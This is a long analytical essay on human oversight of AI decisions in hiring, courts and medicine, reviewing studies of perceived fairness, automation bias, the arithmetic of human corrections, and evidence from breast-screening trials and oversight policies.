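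Students who heard little about the scoring rated the human and the algorithm about equally fair. Others heard that the evaluator would consider their accomplishments, ideas, vocabulary, facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. This information raised the human's fairness rating but not the algorithm's. A human may therefore reassure people only if they know that the human considers more than a score. An employer that adds "a member of our team reviews every decision" to its rejection letters doesn't tell applicants what the reviewer considers.

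Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city for *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018). The participants discussed 15 imaginary cases in which a computer made decisions such as refusing a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. One participant, whose words became the paper's title, objected that the computer took no account of the person's actual ability. Several others pointed out that someone who resembles past defaulters may still repay, much as Milton Fosque complained that a risk score ignored his sobriety.

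Not everyone objected to the use of statistics. One participant thought it reasonable to charge young men more for car insurance because they have more accidents. Another was happy for the computer to refuse a loan to someone with existing debts, because it based the decision on the applicant's own past behaviour. People seem to object less to statistics about what a person has done than to statistics about similar people.

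Binns and colleagues found some support for this in an online experiment where 65 people compared four kinds of explanation for the same refusal. The least popular kind described a similar earlier customer, such as a driver who went on to have an accident. People thought it fairer to hear what would have changed the result, such as driving less at night. But when 325 other people each saw only one kind of explanation, the kind made little difference. Every decision was automated, so the experiments can't show whether people would have complained less about a bank manager who used the same statistics.

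Teachers' grading doesn't fit this explanation well. Teachers know their students and can tell a lazy essay from one written in a bad week, yet college students in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* rated AI as a fairer evaluator than teachers, apparently because they thought its grading was more transparent. Teachers who know their students can also have favourites, so a student who suspects that her teacher dislikes her may prefer to be graded by AI.

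### Respect

The idea that attention itself matters is older than AI hiring. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people react to different ways of settling disputes. Their work began procedural justice theory, which holds that people care how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. People in a dispute especially value the chance to make their case. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued this chance largely for the control it gave them, since presenting evidence improves the odds of a fair result.

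Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people care about more than control. They also take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group. An official who listens to people shows them that they matter, which they value even when the decision goes against them.

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment in which an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, although their opinion couldn't change the target. Those who spoke beforehand rated it fairer still. Both feeling respected and hoping to influence the target seem to have mattered.

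If a person's attention works in the same way, people should want a human in the loop even when that person won't change the result. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared evaluations by AI and by humans in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*. They acknowledge that workers may see algorithms as biased, but argue that a crucial risk is that workers find algorithmic evaluations lacking in respect and dignity.

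HCAMag's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments with nearly 700 people, led by Choi Sungwoo of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. When AI made the decisions about promotion or performance, participants felt less committed to the organisation and more inclined to leave and to retaliate. The researchers attributed this to participants' belief that AI lacks empathy and can't consider individual circumstances.

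That attribution mixes two explanations that are hard to separate, because ignoring everything particular about someone is one way to disrespect them. Newman and colleagues make the same point about an employee who loses a promotion because nobody looked at the relevant facts. But they doubt that respect explains most of their own results, since many of their participants were onlookers who had not been slighted and still thought the algorithm less fair.

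Other results suggest that the attention need not come from a human. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, an appeal to the same software raised fairness ratings about as much as an appeal to a human reviewer. People evidently place some value on a chance to make their case, even when software reviews it. One person interviewed by Binns and colleagues called the computer "rude", which implies that a computer could also be polite.

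Gescher tested three mixtures of human and AI evaluation on 797 employees and found that some weren't generally seen as fairer than full automation. If any human attention conveyed respect, all three should have seemed fairer. The employees' favourite had people and AI each do the parts of the evaluation they were good at, which seems to reflect a preference for competence more than for respect.

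Employers have little direct evidence on whether adding a human restores respect. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links algorithmic evaluation to a feeling of dehumanisation, and through it to lower job satisfaction. It recommends routine human oversight of promotions, ratings and discipline, but adds that the study didn't test whether such measures work.

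### Responsibility

Binns and colleagues start from the idea that people make mistakes and have biases, but others can at least demand their reasons and hold them accountable, which they cannot do with software. For example, a job applicant can ask a recruiter to justify a rejection, and an employer can discipline a recruiter who has no good answer.

People affected by decisions do ask who is responsible for them. The Amsterdam landlords interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues, for example, wanted to know this before they contested a warning. People also seem to hold professionals responsible for the tools they use. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

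The best experimental evidence may come from Henning and Langenbach's test of official letters in Germany. When neither letter gave reasons, people rated the one signed by an official as fairer, even though the signature was the only human element. A signature mainly tells the recipient who is responsible for the decision, though many readers presumably assumed that the official had also looked at the file.

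In the same experiment, most of the gap disappeared when both letters gave the specific reason for the decision, even though the automated letter still had nobody's name on it. This is the result that least fits the idea that people want someone to blame, because a reason doesn't identify anyone. Perhaps people who seem to want someone to answer for a decision mostly want to know why it was made.

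Some people are also more forgiving when no person is responsible. One interviewee told Binns and colleagues that it was hard to say whether a computer had been fair, because it just does what someone tells it. To a few participants, fairness seemed irrelevant because the machine had no intentions. An employer might therefore face less anger over a rejection by software than over the same rejection by a manager, who could have chosen otherwise.

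None of these studies varied responsibility on its own. To test its effect directly, researchers could keep the recruiter's work and the error rate the same, and tell only half the applicants that a particular manager must answer complaints and loses pay for wrongful rejections. They could also add a version with no human, in which the company pays compensation whenever its software wrongly rejects someone. If people liked this version as much, they would want responsibility but not necessarily a human in the loop.

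### If people knew that the human rarely changed anything

In most of these experiments, participants could imagine that the human actively caught the AI's mistakes. They might react differently if an employer admitted that its recruiter reviewed 1,000 of the AI's recommendations last year and changed ten.

For applicants, the appeal of control would mostly disappear, since they would have little hope of persuading the recruiter. They might even resent the review. Honeycutt and colleagues cite two psychology studies in which people trusted a decision-maker more if they could give their views, but less if the decision-maker then ignored them. The recruiter might still be content, since the forecasters who could move a figure by two percentiles liked having that power and used only part of it.

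The individual-case explanation depends on why the reviewer changed only ten of the AI's 1,000 decisions. He may have read all 1,000 files closely and agreed with the AI 990 times, in which case every applicant got individual attention. Or he may have clicked "approve" 990 times without reading the files. Outsiders can't tell which he did, and an applicant who hears only that he changes 1% of decisions will probably suspect the second.

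People could still feel respected when a human reviewer rarely changes the AI's decisions, because the students in the 1990 experiment valued being heard even when it couldn't affect their target. But the experimenter did listen to them. Applicants who learn that the recruiter spent ten seconds on each file may well feel more insulted than if the company had never mentioned him.

Responsibility would be the easiest to preserve, at least formally, because the recruiter approved all 1,000 decisions whether or not he thought about them. But applicants might not find this comforting, and it might not be right to blame him for an AI mistake he had no time to notice.

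Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gives a rough idea of how much reassurance would remain. An official who usually followed the algorithm raised perceived fairness only about a third as much as one who fully analysed every case. But such an official both does less work and has less influence, so either could explain the smaller gain.

Researchers could test whether people want individual attention or respect, or a chance to influence the decision, by independently varying what they tell people about how long the human spends on each case and how often the human changes the result. If people want attention or respect, a recruiter who spends 20 minutes on each file and changes 1% of decisions should reassure them more than one who spends ten seconds and changes 10%. If they want influence, they should prefer the second recruiter.

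## Whether the human makes the decisions better

A recruiter who changes 1% of an AI's decisions might be catching its worst mistakes or adding new ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured both people's willingness to use an algorithm and the accuracy of the results. In autumn 2021 they had 292 people in Zurich forecast students' ranks on a maths test, a task taken from Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's. One group had to submit each estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

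People who couldn't adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time, and letting people adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. That increase is only about 3%, and with p = 0.04 the true increase could be close to zero. But people usually expect a human to improve the decisions, and there was no sign of that here.

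These participants did poorly as overseers meant to catch bad mistakes. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations with large errors (at least 26 percentiles) and 64% of those with small errors. They also made smaller adjustments to the recommendations with large errors (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for those with small errors).

The participants changed most of the estimates, so they were making an effort. Their changes probably didn't help because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did. If a student from a poor family with no plans for college happens to be brilliant at maths, nothing in those facts shows it. By a rough calculation, random changes of the same size would have raised the average error by at least one percentile, so the participants did know something, but not enough to make up for the noise they added. A recruiter who can phone a former employer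 is in a better position, because they can get information the model doesn't have.

Most participants were students, 54% of them at the technical university ETH Zurich. Experienced admissions officers might do better, but Sele and Chugunova suspect that experts might do worse because they tend to give less weight to advice.

A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if it persuades people to use a better tool. In Zurich the model was no better than the human estimates, so the loss wasn't worth accepting. For the 7-point rise in uptake to offset the 0.6 percentiles of added error, the human estimates would have had to be about 9 percentiles worse than the model's (0.6 / 0.07). With the 24-point rise that Dietvorst and colleagues found online, a gap of 2.5 percentiles would have been enough.

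### When a correction helps

Suppose an AI gets a share $e$ of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. A human reviews all of them, corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones, and overturns a share $f$ of the right ones. The error rate after the review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

which is lower than $e$ only if $ec > (1-e)f$.

If an AI makes 1,000 decisions and errs in 10% of them, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 40 decisions. If he also overturns 5% of the right decisions, he introduces 45 new errors, and the error rate rises to 10.5%. If he overturns only 2% of them, he introduces 18, and the error rate falls to 7.8%. He corrects the same 40 errors in both cases, so examples of people he helped can't show whether he lowered the error rate.

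The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right decisions to spoil.

| AI's error rate | $c$ must be at least this many times $f$ | Highest $f$ at which a reviewer with $c$ = 40% does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who overturns 3% of right decisions is therefore useful when the AI errs 10% of the time and harmful when it errs 5% of the time, even if he reviews the same way in both cases. In practice, his reviewing would probably change as the AI improved. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which lowers $c$, but he may also trust the AI more and interfere less, which lowers $f$. If he ends up approving everything, $c$ and $f$ are both zero and the error rate is the same as the AI's, so this nominal oversight has no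 direct effect on accuracy.

How often a human overrules an AI doesn't show whether the human improves its decisions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that prison officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. If an AI had a 10% error rate, overruling 3.2% of its decisions could reduce the error rate to 6.8% if every change was a correction, or raise it to 13.2% if every change was a mistake. Measuring the effect requires knowing which decisions were right, and employers, for example, rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

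Agudo and colleagues also report that only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. "High risk" may only mean a higher risk than other inmates, in which case a rating can be reasonable even though most people who get it don't reoffend. The 18% figure by itself therefore doesn't show that officials accepted many mistaken ratings.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose software clears 10,000 mammograms, 50 of which show a cancer it missed. A doctor who looks again finds 20 of the cancers but calls back 3% of the healthy women, about 300, for tests they don't need. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 330. But the doctor still helps if missing a cancer is more than 15 times as bad as an unnecessary test, and most people would say it is. In general, if each error the human fixes would have done harm $L_1$ and each new one does harm $L_2$, the human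 helps when $ecL_1 > (1-e)fL_2$.

Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances can also harm different people. If a recruiter rereads only the applications that the software rejected, the review can't hurt applicants who already passed, and it helps some of those who were rejected. The employer pays for the recruiter's time and interviews more unsuitable people. A qualified applicant could reasonably want this review even if it increases the total number of errors.

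Under the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, effective oversight must reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

### People and AI together, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

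| Human with AI, compared with... | Average difference in performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| the human alone | +0.64 |
| whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| whichever did better alone, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

The first row supports the claim that AI helps people make better decisions, and the last row supports the claim that human oversight makes an AI's decisions worse. The first row is relevant if the law or common sense rules out using AI alone, because the choice is then between a person with AI and a person without it. The last row is relevant if someone proposes adding a person to an AI that already decides better than people do.

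Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with research that used the same kind of participants, the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the same help, which was better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

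Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Comparing the combination with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone is also slightly unfair to the combination, because scores are noisy and the higher one is usually partly luck. Still, that bias is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation. Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference.

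The newest of these experiments is more than three years old, and AI has improved far more than people have since then. If the pattern still holds, many tasks have moved from the third row of the table to the last.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is one reason why people fail to correct an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

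The last column of the table combines the two results in the proportions of the experiment. For comparison, 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

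By this calculation, the most experienced radiologists barely improved on the suggestions, and the others would have done better to accept every one. They followed wrong suggestions and also departed from nearly a fifth of the right ones. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong and the most experienced radiologists had reacted the same way, their error rate would have been about 21%, twice that of the suggestions.

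These figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real clinic. Two good radiologists can differ by one step on the scale without either missing a cancer. Sánchez also points out that real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one and that no patient's health was at stake in the study.

People can also become more likely to miss a problem when an AI fails to flag it, which is the kind of error a human in the loop is meant to catch. In a small British study that Sánchez describes, ten professional readers of breast scans examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

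Teaching physicians about AI doesn't seem to stop its mistakes from misleading them. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who got some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison. In another experiment, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

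People may also get worse at catching errors over time. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance by relying on the software, but a different mix of patients could also explain the drop over such a short period.

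### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, people trusted an eye doctor more if the doctor judged the case before looking at the AI's diagnosis. Agudo and colleagues tested whether this order leads to better decisions. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

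Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and could confirm or change it. Everyone could answer high, medium or low.

In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. But once the first group saw the wrong rating, only 43.2% of them still gave the right answer. That is close to the 34.2% among people who saw the rating at the start, and the difference could be due to chance.

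Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, but 67 settled on "medium". The AI had made them unsure of something that most people could work out from the witness statements alone. Standard measures of automation bias count how often people accept wrong advice, so they would miss most of this damage.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its rating made better initial judgements than people who saw the rating first. But when both groups then confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference, whereas people in the first experiment had done better after seeing the AI's rating.

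So judging first protects the first judgement but not necessarily the final one. Other studies found more benefit from judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people choosing ingredients with fewer carbohydrates also did better when the AI's advice was wrong if they had committed to an answer beforehand.

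A hospital or court could make better use of the first judgement by recording it and sending any disagreement with the AI to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles conflicts. They didn't test it, and the extra review would be expensive if disagreements were common.

### Overseers with preferences of their own

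A human in the loop is also meant to stop an AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

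A third of the professionals had no AI. A third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from one that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had. They call all these professionals overseers, but here they count as human deciders because they made each choice themselves.

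The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI's advice as the fair AI's, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI, while with the discriminatory AI they became biased against women and Italians.

The AI's bias influenced the professionals even though they often ignored its advice. When it graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

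Participants' own preferences also affected their decisions, about as much with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they would put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Recruiters may therefore not see it as their job to overrule biased software, even if their employer hopes they will.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite research, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) study of public-sector decisions, which found that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen found such a pattern in another 2019 experiment, where participants followed an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for Black defendants or a low risk for white ones. An overseer who does this could correct many of the AI's mistakes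 about one group and hardly any about another, so the total error rate might fall while the decisions became less fair.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to reduce such bias by showing 48 Americans a chart of an AI's ethnic bias next to its advice on parole. Participants were right about 60% of the time whether they had no AI, the advice alone, or the advice and the chart, which is unsurprising because the simulated advice was wrong half the time. But the gap between their accuracy for Black and white candidates shrank from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with the advice alone and 11 with the chart added. The researchers conclude that the charts made people fairer.

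The number of decisions could explain this just as well. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with the advice and 32 with the chart, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. Unbiased people who are right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce.

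### Tests with newer AI

Much of this evidence comes from studies of AI systems that are several years old, or of fictitious ones, as in the experiments by Dratsch and by Agudo. Language models differ from these systems in that they can generate answers to open questions and arguments for those answers.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from it because they dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The result may not be typical. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026)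 mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people still find it easier to recognise a right answer than to notice a wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two best candidate answers to 122 questions on which the AI had little confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's first choice was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Unlike the suggestions to the radiologists, the AI's help didn't make people less accurate on the questions it got wrong. Showing two answers may prevent people from fixing on one.

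AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of an agent that uses a computer. With the standard display, which lists everything the agent did, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence is a problem because overseers have to know when to look again.

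A doctor's correction can be right when it is made and still do harm later. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines AI that makes a series of decisions about the same patient. Such an AI might still apply the correction a day later, when the patient's condition has changed. The simple arithmetic of $c$ and $f$ counts such a correction as a success. A veto without an explanation has a different weakness, because it gives the AI no information about what was wrong.

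Other recent results are better, including those in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which describes a tool that helps people check whether a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. The tool raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and cut their time by over a quarter. On those figures, it removed nearly half of their errors. But the comparison is with people working alone, as in the first row of Vaccaro and colleagues' results, so it doesn't show whether reviewers using the tool were more accurate than the AI alone.

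There is a lot of research on whether people accept AI in hiring, but surprisingly little on whether human involvement improves the decisions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work on recruitment technology in Denmark, write that few studies have compared how fair humans, AI, and humans with AI actually are when they select candidates.

### Breast screening

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read either by radiologists with AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the two radiologists. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate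 didn't bring more false alarms. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), though this difference could be due to chance.

The trial is much stronger evidence than an experiment with students or invented cases, because real radiologists made decisions about real patients. It shows that adding AI improved on existing practice, but not what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. The results are compatible with the radiologists having made the AI's decisions better or worse. With AI, they detected 80.5% of the cancers, which is 3.5 points better than AI alone if it would have detected 77% with the same number of false alarms, and 3.5 points worse if it would have detected 84%.

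The trial didn't test more human involvement, either. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The AI group had fewer human readings per scan than the other group, and it did better.

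In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared AI alone with human readers. They ran Google's software on the scans of 115,973 women and tracked the women's outcomes over 39 months. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers, including ones that doctors found only years later, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The software correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%).

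Human readers and the software missed partly different cancers, so a person could add something. In a simulation, pairing a human reader with the software detected 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the software alone. But these figures were measured before arbitration, in which further readers settle disagreements. Before arbitration, a second reader can only add suspicious cases, so both detection and false alarms are bound to rise. The number of arbitration readings rose by 60%.

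People can also overrule the AI at arbitration, which makes it a real case of $c$ and $f$. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two British screening centres. They rejected many of the software's false alarms, which made the process more specific, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were diagnosed later. The final results with AI as the second reader were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin set in advance. The arbitrators were probably right to be sceptical overall, because cancer is rare and most alarms are false, but they couldn't see some of the AI's most valuable findings for themselves.

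People can also contribute without reviewing individual cases. When Kelly and colleagues tried the software at two screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, it flagged 11% and 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4% and 5%. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and the newer scans were different. After about two weeks, they noticed the high recall rates and adjusted the threshold. A radiologist who saw only one scan at a time would have had trouble spotting the problem.

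Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Every alert went to a clinician who was free to ignore it. According to Sánchez, when researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

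## Does public acceptance tell us anything about safety?

The patients in those American hospitals would probably have been glad to hear that a clinician saw every sepsis alert. Their approval wouldn't have helped the program find the cases it missed. Yet it is easy to treat public support for human oversight as a sign that the oversight works, and the reasoning sounds sensible when written out in steps:

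1. People accept AI more readily when a human takes part.
2. They do so because they expect the human to catch the AI's errors.
3. Humans do catch the AI's errors.
4. So a system that the public accepts for this reason is safer than the same AI alone.

### Where the reasoning fails

There is good evidence that people accept AI decisions more readily when a human is involved than when AI decides alone. Most studies find this, although in the loan experiment an overseer made no detectable difference.

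However, people often prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI to one who does, even though radiologists using AI in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers without raising more false alarms. This suggests that public acceptance is not a reliable guide to safety. The comparison is imperfect because the people who avoided the doctor using AI had read about ChatGPT, not mammography software. Still, it is inconsistent to count public preferences as evidence of safety when they favour adding a human but ignore them when they favour removing the AI.

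People also want a human involved for reasons other than catching errors. Doubts about accuracy accounted for less than a third of the penalty for AI judges, and job seekers wanted a re-review just as much when the system made few errors. Someone who wants a person to read her file as a courtesy isn't claiming that the person will catch mistakes.

People catch some errors, but they also change correct decisions to wrong ones. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people missed racial bias, the kind of error the public most wants caught. In it, 528 Americans chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. With no AI or a neutral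 one, they chose white and non-white applicants equally often. With a severely biased AI, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

That is far more deference than the Joint Research Centre found among Italian and German professionals, who often ignored the AI's advice. The difference may be partly because the Americans were judging equally qualified applicants, so following the AI didn't mean passing over a better candidate. Even so, their review removed hardly any of the bias.

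Even if the first three claims were all true of a hospital's software, the hospital would have to measure its doctors' changes to know that they correct more decisions than they make worse. Once it had done so, it wouldn't need a poll to establish that the system was safer.

### What acceptance would have to track

Acceptance might still be a rough sign of safety where nobody has measured the errors, much as a full restaurant is a rough sign of good food. For that to work, people would have to accept systems with effective oversight more often than systems with useless oversight. If oversight "works" when the human lowers the error rate and "fails" otherwise, then

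$$\frac{\Pr(\text{works} \mid \text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{fails} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{works})}{\Pr(\text{fails})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{works})}{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{fails})}$$

Suppose human oversight works for half of employers' AI systems. If the public accepts 80% of the systems where it works and 80% of those where it fails, knowing that the public accepts a system leaves the chance that its oversight works at 50%. If the public instead accepts 80% and 60%, respectively, acceptance raises that chance only slightly, to 57%.

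The last fraction is probably close to 1 for most systems. Unlike a diner judging a meal, a rejected job applicant never learns whether the decision was a mistake. She has to go by what the employer tells her, and a promise of human review sounds the same whether the reviewer studies each file or glances at it. Human oversight is one of the cues from which observers infer a system's qualities. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a distinction by Bisconti and colleagues between these inferred qualities and the ones the system has.

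When people are told how the human is involved, they respond to details such as whether an official analyses every case or whether a doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their preferences are reasonable guesses about which arrangement makes fewer mistakes, but when Agudo and colleagues tested having people judge before seeing the AI's answer, it made little difference to final decisions.

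Among people who use AI themselves, acceptance may even be higher for less safe designs. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, committing to an answer first helped people resist wrong advice. But people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). A hospital that let its doctors pick the software they liked best might therefore get the version that lets more errors through. Its patients, if they resemble the participants in the German eye experiments, would prefer the version that makes doctors commit to an answer first.

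### How an oversight rule can protect a flawed system

Public acceptance could also make decisions less safe if it lets a bad system into use. Green (2021) makes this argument about the public sector in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some of the 41 policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight.

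Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to jail people the software recommended releasing, and more often with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score. Green does mention one encouraging evaluation, of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

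Calling the oversight "meaningful" doesn't solve the problem. None of the policies defines the word, though all of them exclude rubber-stamping. They typically call for overseers who can overrule the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information independently. Judges can already overrule algorithms, and Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

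Some guidance documents also say that a decision should count as automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. This gives officials a reason to disagree for the sake of appearances. If the algorithm is usually right, most of these disagreements would replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems by giving the public and lawmakers a false sense of security. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but it allowed the score as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score.

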